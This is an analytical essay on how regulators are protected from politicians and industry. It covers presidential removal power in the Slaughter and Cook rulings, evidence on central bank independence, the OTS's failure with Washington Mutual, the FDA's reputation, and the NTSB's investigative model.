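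Regulators can hardly threaten to close another large audit firm, because Andersen's collapse left only four able to audit the biggest companies. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial that might have destroyed it. If the largest firms know they are too important to close, the PCAOB has to rely more on frequent inspections and penalties for individual partners.

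The PCAOB was nearly abolished in 2025. That May, the House passed a budget bill that would have transferred its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of SEC chair Paul Atkins, and in August the PCAOB postponed a stricter standard for audit firms' quality controls by a year. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair, the former Ernst & Young partner Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. It also approved a 2026 budget about 9% below the previous year's. Some of that saving came from cutting board members' high salaries, which need not weaken inspections. Fewer inspections would be more worrying, because companies still choose and pay their auditors.

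## Protection from dismissal, and who pays the regulator

The audit firms could not dismiss Erica Williams from the PCAOB, but the SEC could, and she left when its chair asked her to. Stopping an industry from choosing its inspectors does not stop politicians from replacing them. Legislators who want to prevent that usually combine several of these devices:

| Device | What it should block | How politicians get around it |
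| --- | --- | --- |
| For-cause protection | Firing an official over a policy disagreement | Finding a pretext, or persuading a court to strike the rule down |
| Long, staggered terms | One president replacing a whole board at once | Pressing members to resign early |
| Party balance | A board made up of one side's loyalists | Leaving the other party's seats empty |
| A budget outside yearly votes | Starving an agency that has annoyed legislators | Changing the funding law, or appointing a head who won't ask for the money |

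For-cause protection lets a president or minister dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. Staggered terms also limit how many seats one president can fill, and longer terms limit it more. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with 14-year terms, so a president fills two seats in four years if nobody leaves early. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices monopolies and unfair business practices, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. A president can expect to fill nearly three of those seats in four years (4 × 5/7 ≈ 2.9), and three is a majority. Many officials leave early, so the real numbers are higher.

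Protection from dismissal and independent funding also depend on each other. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the Federal Reserve's income so that hostile legislators could not underfund it through the yearly budget. But by 2025 the president could fire the bureau's director at will. That February its acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half.

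### How for-cause protection fell

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that a president may fire FTC commissioners for any reason. The ruling probably also ends for-cause protection at most similar agencies.

Congress had used this protection since 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Court first cast doubt on such limits in 1926, in *Myers v. United States*, a case about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that presidents must be able to remove the officials who carry out the laws on their behalf.

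Nine years later the justices limited that reasoning in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative Republican on the FTC, without alleging any misconduct. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, and that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

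Humphrey was an awkward basis for the ruling that protected commissioners from presidents for 91 years, because he may have been too friendly to an industry. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in a separate opinion in *Slaughter* that Humphrey was a former congressman who seems to have owed the job mainly to party loyalty, and that he had close ties to timber companies in the Northwest that the FTC had investigated.

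The Court began to cut back protection from dismissal in 2010, in a case about the PCAOB. Only the SEC could remove the board's members, and only for cause, while SEC commissioners had for-cause protection themselves. The justices ruled that Congress could not stack these two layers of protection. In 2020, in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, they held that Congress could not give for-cause protection to an agency's sole director. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by putting a commission in charge. As the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts, the Court extended the rule in 2021 to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which also had a single director, but still did not decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

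In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the FTC makes binding rules, prosecutes companies and collects penalties in the billions of dollars. He called this executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, and the Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

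Before the ruling, Trump had fired members of several other commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in February 2025 he had ordered independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review. That order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. By the day of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

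### Accountability against independence

Roberts's main argument is that no president can carry out the laws alone, and voters can fairly hold a president responsible only for people the president controls. When officials use power badly, he wrote, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also doubted that independent agencies are independent of politics, because an agency that need not listen to the president tends to listen more to Congress. He supported this with a quotation from a 2001 article that Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in the case, wrote as a professor. If Congress could protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal, Roberts saw no principle that would stop it from protecting the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department.

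Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that accountability matters but argued that the Constitution also values stability and impartial administration. She thought Congress and presidents should decide how to balance these values. She also noted that presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC. They could name its chair, shape its budget, and dismiss a commissioner for neglect or misconduct. The agency's priorities had changed from one administration to the next.

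She argued that the other devices are much weaker without for-cause protection. A president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. She cited the FTC's two remaining commissioners as an example of both.

The argument from blame is strongest for decisions whose results voters can see before the next election, and much weaker for safety. Like the agency director in the earlier example, a president who weakens an inspectorate will probably leave office before anything goes wrong, and a president in a second term cannot run again. Stigler's point about voters also applies, since few will choose a president because of what the FTC does. But Roberts is right that insulation doesn't remove politics, and Humphrey's own career is evidence of that.

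Gorsuch joined the majority but warned about the ruling's consequences. Congress gave independent commissions the power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because no president would control the commissions. Presidents now control those powers as well. Gorsuch would return them to Congress and the courts. Sotomayor doubted that Congress could take power back, since a president can veto the bill and an override needs two thirds of both houses. If she is right, the ruling is far harder to reverse than any single firing.

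### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, a different majority kept Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, in office while her case continued. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. In August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had accused Cook of mortgage fraud. Within days, Trump announced that he was removing her for cause. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

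In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government did not dispute that Congress could protect governors from dismissal. It argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, and that almost any concern about an official's conduct or fitness would count as "cause". The justices rejected both claims by five votes to four. Roberts wrote that cause depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The question is whether the alleged misconduct shows that the person is unfit for the job, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

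The Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook met this standard. It ruled for her because Trump had not followed the procedure the law requires. A governor must receive some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, though the response can be entirely in writing.

Roberts also explained, on historical grounds, why the Constitution allows this protection for the Federal Reserve but not for the FTC. The first Congress created a national bank in 1791 that was largely free of presidential control, because Alexander Hamilton feared that even the suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. A second bank followed in 1816, and Roberts placed the Federal Reserve in that tradition. Sotomayor agreed with the result but could not see why the founders' reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. People might well worry about political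 manipulation of nuclear licenses too.

The dissenters were also divided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas would have either left the constitutional question alone or struck the protection down. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the question was outside the case and saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Roberts wrote in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Congress may therefore be unable to protect another regulator, such as one for AI, by housing it in the Federal Reserve.

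### The second attempt to remove Cook

The ruling identified the procedure the White House had skipped, and Trump soon tried again to remove Fed Governor Lisa Cook. A letter of August 5 gave her 21 days to answer the allegations in writing, according to CNN's *White House renews its attempt to remove Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Prosecutors had not charged her with any crime. Her lawyer replied that she "has never committed mortgage fraud or any intentional wrongdoing", according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook pushes back on Trump firing threat*.

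In October Trump created a committee of inquiry to examine the accusation and recommend whether to fire her. Taft had convened a committee of the same name before deciding whether to dismiss two customs officials, and Roberts had mentioned it in *Cook* as an example of more process than the law requires. Cook's lawyers called the new committee "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* quotes her lawyer as saying that she had "no legal obligation" to appear. In early November committee member Kevin Hassett said the hearing had moved to December, according to The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

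A president can probably meet the requirement of a hearing without making the hearing impartial. If so, Cook's real protection is a judge's later view of what counts as cause. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that the justices left cause undefined. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* notes that they also left open whether a president can fire the heads of the 12 regional reserve banks, who take turns voting on interest rates. An unresolved accusation might also influence a governor's votes even if it never leads to a dismissal, a possibility that worried Roberts.

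### Does independence change results?

Sotomayor conceded that neither she nor the majority could be certain whether more presidential control would bring the promised benefits. Economists have tested the opposite claim, that independence improves results, far more thoroughly for central banks than for any other kind of agency.

Robert Barro and David Gordon set out the theory in 1983. Unexpected inflation briefly raises employment, which tempts governments, especially before elections. Suppose inflation of π costs the policymaker (a/2)π², and a surprise brings a gain of b(π − πᵉ), where πᵉ is the inflation that the public expects. The policymaker will raise inflation until the extra cost, aπ, equals the extra gain, b. That gives

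π = b/a

The public can work this out too and expects inflation of b/a, so the inflation surprises nobody and creates no extra jobs. With b = 6 and a = 1, inflation is 6%. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker's a is 3, inflation falls to 2%. But the government will always be tempted to overrule or replace this banker, so the appointment works only if that is hard to do.

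The best-known test is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), in which Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence from 1 (least) to 4 (most).

| Country | Independence score | Average yearly inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 4 | 3.0% |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2% |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1% |
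| United Kingdom | 2 | 6.7% |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6% |

Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and Alesina and Summers found no sign that they also had slower growth or higher unemployment.

Adam Posen objected that something else might explain both central bank independence and low inflation. One possibility is public hostility to inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation will punish politicians who allow it, however independent the central bank is by law. Posen himself argued that banks and other financial firms lobby both for low inflation and for a central bank that will deliver it. Once he accounted for the strength of this lobby, the bank's legal independence no longer predicted inflation. Bernd Hayo later found in European opinion surveys that people in low-inflation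 countries were more sensitive to rising prices. That fits the explanation based on public hostility, although decades of stable prices might also make people value them more.

An institution's legal independence can also differ from its independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries and found that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was a better guide to a bank's actual independence. Argentina replaced its central bank governor about once a year between 1950 and 1989, regardless of the governor's legal protections.

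Newer studies follow many more countries over time, which helps separate the effects of banking law from those of national culture, which changes more slowly. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence, with a stronger effect in more democratic countries. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that reforms worked best where checks on politicians were moderate. Rulers who faced very weak checks ignored the new law, while countries with strong checks already had fairly sound policy. Governments still choose when to reform, so these studies can't isolate the effect of reform as well as an experiment could.

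Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022, though energy prices rose worldwide that year. Thomas Drechsel measured presidential pressure on the Federal Reserve by counting how often presidents met or spoke with its officials. To separate pressure from ordinary contact, he used Richard Nixon's campaign for easier money before the 1972 election. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises American prices by more than 8%. Nixon never fired a Federal Reserve governor, so his pressure evidently worked despite for-cause protection.

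Independence probably does lower inflation, but by less than the 1993 comparison suggests. The implications for a regulator of factories or reactors are less clear. The public can tell when an independent central bank is failing, because anyone can check its target every month, but they can't see a safety regulator's successes. The nearest evidence from ordinary regulation concerns electricity. John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001 and scored them on whether they had a regulatory law, an autonomous regulator, funding from license fees, and freedom from civil service pay scales. Countries with more of these had more generating capacity per person. That suggests investors trusted such regulators, but it doesn't show that the regulators were tough on the companies.

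### Independence by treaty

European governments protected the European Central Bank (ECB) more firmly by writing its independence into a treaty that they can change only if every member state ratifies the change. The treaty forbids the ECB from taking instructions from any government. Its executive board members serve a single eight-year term, so they don't have to worry about reappointment. A government may remove its national central bank governor, who sits on the ECB's council, only if the governor commits serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for the job. A dismissed governor can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

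Latvia tested this in 2018, when its anti-corruption agency detained the central bank's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of bribery and barred him from working. A year later the Court of Justice annulled the ban because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of misconduct. A Latvian court later convicted him of bribery, and he appealed. The treaty gives governors a review by judges whom no single government controls, and Cook cannot count on that independence from a White House committee. But rules that prevent removal on a pretext also delay the removal of someone who may deserve it. And a bank whose leaders no parliament can dismiss, and whose rules no parliament can easily change, is close to the independent will that Madison feared.

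### Several regulators, or a choice of regulator

Job security protects a regulator against politicians. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1999) proposed splitting a regulator's work to protect against industry influence. In their model, a firm has two secrets about its costs. A single regulator who looks for both may learn exactly how much silence is worth to the firm and bargain accordingly. If the legislature assigns each secret to a different regulator, neither knows what the other has found, so neither knows what silence is worth, and corrupt deals become harder to make. Splitting the work doesn't have this benefit if the regulators are honest, and it fails if they collude with each other.

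Overlapping regulators can also reduce the reward needed to keep an official honest. In the earlier example of the utility, one official needed a $3 million reward to reveal $10 million of overstated costs. If two officials hold the same proof and either can reveal it, the firm has to silence both out of the same $10 million, so at least one of them will get an offer worth no more than $1.5 million. Half the original reward is then enough to keep one of them honest.

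All this assumes that either regulator can act alone. Rivalry has the opposite effect if the firm can pick which regulator it answers to. Suppose two regulators each have an independent 30% chance of being too lenient. If either can stop the firm, the firm escapes only when both are lenient, which happens 9% of the time. If the firm can choose its regulator, it escapes when at least one is lenient, which happens 51% of the time.

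American banks had this kind of choice. Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which specialize in home loans. The OTS got its funding from fees paid by the thrifts it supervised. A thrift could leave the OTS by changing its charter, the license that determines which agency oversees it, and would then pay its fees to the new agency.

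In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, switched from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the OTS. *The Washington Post* later reported that OTS officials had courted Countrywide by presenting themselves as a less antagonistic regulator. Countrywide was making large numbers of risky loans, and within a year it was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

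Washington Mutual was the largest thrift overseen by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. A US Senate subcommittee found that OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008. But the agency kept rating the bank as fundamentally sound until February 2008, and largely relied on the bank's managers to fix the problems. In one e-mail, OTS director John Reich called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". Depositors withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days in September 2008, and Washington Mutual, with about $300 billion in assets, became the largest bank failure in American history.

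The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a second regulator, would have had to repay Washington Mutual's depositors if the bank failed. It wanted a worse rating for the bank and a closer look at its loans, but it depended on the OTS for access, and the OTS resisted for months. The OTS lowered its rating to match the FDIC's only a week before the bank failed. Washington Mutual had two regulators with different incentives, as Laffont and Martimort would recommend, but the FDIC, which had a reason to be strict, could not act alone.

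Fees were only part of the problem. The OTS was also part of the Treasury, and its directors were appointed by an administration that wanted lighter regulation. In 2003 Reich's predecessor, James Gilleran, posed for photographers with a chainsaw over a stack of banking rules. So the history of the OTS cannot show how much its funding mattered.

State-chartered banks offer a better comparison because state and federal supervisors take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks in states with more lenient supervisors were also more likely to fail. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that officials' hopes of industry jobs explained the leniency. Differences in resources and concern for the local economy seemed to matter more. The results show that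 a bank can gain a lot by choosing its supervisor, even if nobody is corrupt.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Comptroller's office the following year. The Comptroller's office is still funded by fees, and banks can still choose between a state and a national charter.

### Protected from politicians, exposed to industry

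Funding a regulator outside Congress's yearly budget votes is supposed to make it independent, but it left the OTS dependent on Washington Mutual. The Federal Reserve has a milder version of the same problem. It is the best-protected regulator in the United States, yet bankers help choose the directors of its regional banks. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank until the day his bank failed. Such directors have no role in supervising banks, but the arrangement does little to encourage distance between the Federal Reserve and the banks it supervises.

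An industry can still influence its regulator when politicians control the budget, because it can lobby the politicians. Until 2008 the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy American mortgages. The companies paid its costs, but Congress set the amount every year. In 2004, while OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, a Senate spending bill included a provision to withhold $10 million from the agency until the president replaced its director. OFHEO later reported that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had worked to create this kind of pressure. The investigators were right about the accounts, and Fannie Mae had to erase billions of dollars in past profits.

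The industry funded both agencies. Washington Mutual had power over the OTS because it could take its fees to another regulator, and Fannie Mae had power over OFHEO because legislators could cut the agency's funding. A compulsory charge, set by a formula in law and paid to a regulator that the firm cannot leave, would have removed both sources of power. The European Central Bank has charged the largest banks in the euro area in roughly this way since it began supervising them in 2014. A bank comes under its direct supervision mainly because of its size, so changing its license would not help it escape.

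Congress did something similar in 2008, when it replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The new agency could charge the companies without a yearly vote, and the president could fire its director only for cause. The Supreme Court removed that protection in 2021, so the president can now fire the director at will, though the agency's budget is still secure. Pulte was director under these terms when he accused Cook. He may have acted entirely on his own initiative, but he would have found it hard to refuse if the president had asked him to make the accusation.

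## What has kept some regulators effective

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, has few of the Federal Reserve's legal protections. The president can dismiss its commissioner at will, Congress votes on its budget every year, and fees from the companies it regulates supply nearly half of its money. Yet for decades its staff have refused or delayed products worth billions of dollars to some of the world's largest firms. So a regulator can be effective without strong legal protection from politicians, though such protection may help.

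### How a reputation protects an agency

In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2010) traces the FDA's strength mainly to its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies, politicians and the public. These audiences care about different things, such as the agency's results, technical skill, ethics and procedural fairness. A president who overrules a trusted agency risks being blamed if patients then die. Reputation also gives officials a personal reason to be strict, because a reviewer who approves a dangerous drug loses the respect of other doctors and scientists.

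Suppose the agency would lose 100 units of reputation if it approved a dangerous drug, and another month of study would cut the chance of missing a danger from 5% to 3%. Waiting would then save two units on average, so the agency will wait if a month of complaints from the company and its patients would damage its reputation by less than that. Later, another month might only cut the chance from 1% to 0.9%, saving a tenth of a unit, and the agency will probably approve the drug.

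The FDA got its power over new drugs after more than 100 people died in 1937 from elixir of sulfanilamide, an untested liquid medicine. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the agency in August 1960. A month later the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany, and Kelsey's superiors gave her the application because it looked easy. She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought the evidence was poor. Kelsey kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time, while the company phoned, visited and complained to her superiors. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British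 medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took the drug. She had studied the effects of quinine on pregnant rabbits during the Second World War, and she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, which the company did not have. That November a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application.

Kelsey was also lucky. She had no proof that thalidomide harmed fetuses, and her superiors might have given way if the news from Germany had come a year or two later. Her refusal didn't protect everyone, because Richardson-Merrell had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, which the FDA had little power to control.

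Kelsey's story reached the newspapers in July 1962. In October, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, ended automatic approval, and gave the FDA control over trials. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter called the refusal to approve thalidomide the "most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation.

During the 1950s, FDA reviewers had already begun asking companies for evidence that their drugs worked, so in 1962 Congress partly wrote existing practice into law. Carpenter rejects the idea that "catastrophe itself is the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy", in a passage quoted in Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*. The public mood also helped, because thalidomide seemed to confirm that nobody was controlling science. Warsh (2018), who worked from Kelsey's papers, notes that Americans were worried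 about radioactive fallout and had just read extracts from *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides.

A strict agency can also do harm. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half without making them much more effective. Other countries also saw fewer new drugs in those years, so the law may not explain the whole fall. But the FDA might still be too slow, because it gets little blame when patients die waiting for a good drug. Those patients rarely know that a reviewer was holding it up. AIDS patients did know, and in October 1988 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, and the agency sped up its reviews for serious diseases.

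### OxyContin

In December 1995 the same agency approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. According to the label, the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". No clinical study had tested this claim. Users found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. Purdue's sales staff used the sentence to reassure doctors, and yearly sales rose from about $48 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in 2000. The FDA removed the sentence in 2001 and added its strongest type of warning. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction.

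Curtis Wright, who led the FDA's medical review of OxyContin, left the agency in 1997 and soon went to work for Purdue. A 2006 Justice Department memo describes Purdue employees spending several days in a rented room near Wright's office, helping with documents for the review. Nobody has proved that Wright was thinking of a future job, but a single official could make a decision worth a fortune to the company, and the company could easily reward it. Both features are dangerous in Laffont and Tirole's model.

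The FDA's reputation probably gave little protection because the people the agency wanted to impress weren't worried about this danger. Reviewers studied what the drug did to patients who took it as directed, while much of the harm came to people who crushed it or became addicted. Many pain specialists thought that doctors were too afraid of opioids. The agency therefore lost no respect over a generous label in the profession that mattered most to it, at least until people in Maine and Appalachia started dying.

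Industry fees may also have changed the FDA. Companies began paying for drug reviews in 1992, and the FDA accepted deadlines in exchange. According to Wallach, Carpenter finds little evidence that the FDA protects established drug companies from competitors, but he thinks that the fees have let the industry shape the debate about drug regulation and that reviews have become hurried. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs.

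### The FDA under political pressure

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether the agency's reputation could protect it from presidential pressure. *Executive Capture of Agency Decisionmaking* (Whelan, 2022) describes how the Trump administration pressed the FDA to authorize unproven treatments. In March 2020 the agency authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug Trump had praised, and withdrew the authorization in June. That fall, FDA officials wanted vaccine makers to follow volunteers for about two months after their last dose before seeking authorization, which made a vaccine before the election very unlikely. The White House held up guidance containing this standard for weeks, but the FDA published the standard anyway in October.

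The heads of nine vaccine makers had helped in September by publicly promising to wait for solid evidence. They needed people to trust their vaccines, and few would have trusted one that a president appeared to have forced through. A strict regulator's approval is worth more to a drug company than a lenient one's, which gives the industry some reason to protect the agency. Offshore oil producers and railroads have no such reason, since their customers don't care whether a regulator approved the drilling or the freight rates.

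The FDA has since lost much of its stability. In March 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. In April Sara Brenner, a senior FDA official, told vaccine staff to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). The FDA approved the vaccine in May, but with restrictions and study requirements it had not previously imposed. Brenner also helped run a program that sped up approval of drugs the administration favored. Democrats in Congress and outside lawyers questioned whether the program met the agency's scientific standards.

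Marty Makary resigned as FDA commissioner in May 2026, after a series of scientific disputes, firings and leaks. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer, then led the agency temporarily. Trump withdrew a nominee for the permanent job in November. Diamantas resigned on December 4, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026) in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Sara Brenner then became acting commissioner. Temporary heads can usually serve only 210 days. Some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

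These events show that politicians will sometimes accept the political consequences of interfering with a respected agency, or may think those consequences have become less serious. They don't prove that the FDA now makes worse decisions about drugs. But experts who leave take their skill with them, so a later president could restore the budget long before the agency regained its expertise.

### Public-health agencies and the firearms bureau

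Cuéllar (2014), in *Modeling Partial Agency Autonomy in Public-Health Policymaking*, applies a similar argument to several agencies. An agency has "partial autonomy" when its officials bring about an important change that the influence of interest groups and politicians doesn't explain. In Cuéllar's model, a politician decides whether to give an agency power without being sure that its officials share the politician's goals. If the agency acts against the politician's wishes, the politician can overrule it, but loses something by doing so. Officials can increase that loss in advance by building expertise, a good reputation and a coalition of allies.

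Around 1980, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks illness in the United States, suspected that aspirin could cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous condition, in children with viral infections. The FDA agreed to a joint warning, but the aspirin industry objected and asked for more time. The CDC published its evidence anyway. The White House reportedly intervened, and the CDC had to do a second study. The results were compelling, and aspirin now carries a warning. The CDC was in a weak position because many people thought it had overreacted to swine flu in 1976. Cuéllar thinks this made its officials reluctant to fight the FDA openly.

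He contrasts public-health agencies with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses and inspects American gun dealers. Public-health agencies often work under broad laws that let them try new policies and build a record, but Congress gave the ATF narrow ones. Without a warrant, the bureau may routinely inspect a dealer only once a year, and conditions attached to its budget stop it from putting gun sales records into a searchable database. These limits make it look ineffective even to people who support its mission, which makes it easier to weaken further.

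*ATF Captured by the Gun Lobby* (2022), by the gun-control advocacy group Giffords, reports that inspectors found violations in 48% of dealer inspections between 2016 and 2020, yet about 99% of the violators stayed open. Those figures don't establish capture, because some violations are paperwork errors and the law lets the ATF revoke a license only for willful violations. The Biden administration introduced a "zero tolerance" policy for serious violations in 2021. According to The Fulcrum, the Trump administration repealed it, invited dealers who had lost their licenses to reapply, and moved hundreds of agents to immigration work. Gun owners judge failure differently. Tuccille (2026), in *ATF Rule Changes Could Ease Restrictions for Gun Owners and Dealers*, welcomed the bureau's latest changes as relief from excessive rules.

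Public opinion may not fully explain why the ATF is weak. *Loaded Chambers* (Iwasaki, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared state gun laws with public opinion and concluded that organized groups matter more. In 36 states, between 80% and 90% of people support universal background checks, but only 8 of those states have adopted them.

Cuéllar's comparison can't isolate the effect of reputation, because the agencies differ in their laws, opponents and subjects. Guns divide Americans more than food poisoning does, and Cuéllar himself expects the CDC to lose some of its reputation if it took on firearms. Wallach also objects to one of Cuéllar's examples of success, the FDA's long campaign to regulate tobacco. The Supreme Court blocked the FDA's first attempt in 2000, and Congress gave it that power in 2009. Cuéllar treats this as a victory over the industry, but Philip Morris, the largest American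 cigarette company, had lobbied for the law. The company may have wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors, which would be the kind of capture Stigler described.

### Investigators who cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't fine a company, ground an aircraft or write a rule. In 2007, it handled more than 2,000 accidents a year with fewer than 400 employees (NTSB, 2007).

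After a plane crash, the board's staff lead the investigation, but they invite the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA to contribute engineers. Lawyers may not take part. The investigators get knowledge that only the industry has, and the participants have reasons to correct one another, because a manufacturer would usually rather blame the pilots and the pilots' union would rather blame the aircraft. Participants can submit their own conclusions, but they don't write the report. The board's five members vote on the probable cause in public. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned in 2000 that companies facing lawsuits might still try to steer an investigation, and that the board needed more experts of its own.

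Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. But the department also ran air traffic control and wrote the safety rules, so an investigation might find the department at fault. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* says Congress moved the board out in 1974 because an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The transportation secretary must reply to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days. The secretary may refuse, but the refusal goes on the public record, where journalists and lawyers can find it after a later crash.

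By August 2024, the National Transportation Safety Board had issued over 15,500 recommendations and closed more than 12,700 of them. Recipients had carried out 82% of the closed ones. Even if nobody acted on those still open, about two thirds of all the recommendations would have been carried out. The 82% figure somewhat overstates the board's success, because a new warning label counts the same as a redesigned aircraft, and investigators may avoid proposing what they know a company will refuse. The most expensive proposals can take decades to be adopted. By 1970 the board was urging railroads to install automatic braking, but Congress didn't require it until 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railroads finished the work in 2020.

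Still, a body without power to regulate has some advantages. It has no permits to grant, so a company gains less by winning it over. It can also criticize the FAA without admitting a mistake of its own. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the board reported that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times since late 2021, according to data the FAA had held for years but not acted on. The board called for a permanent ban on helicopters on part of a helicopter route near the airport when certain runways were in use, and the FAA agreed.

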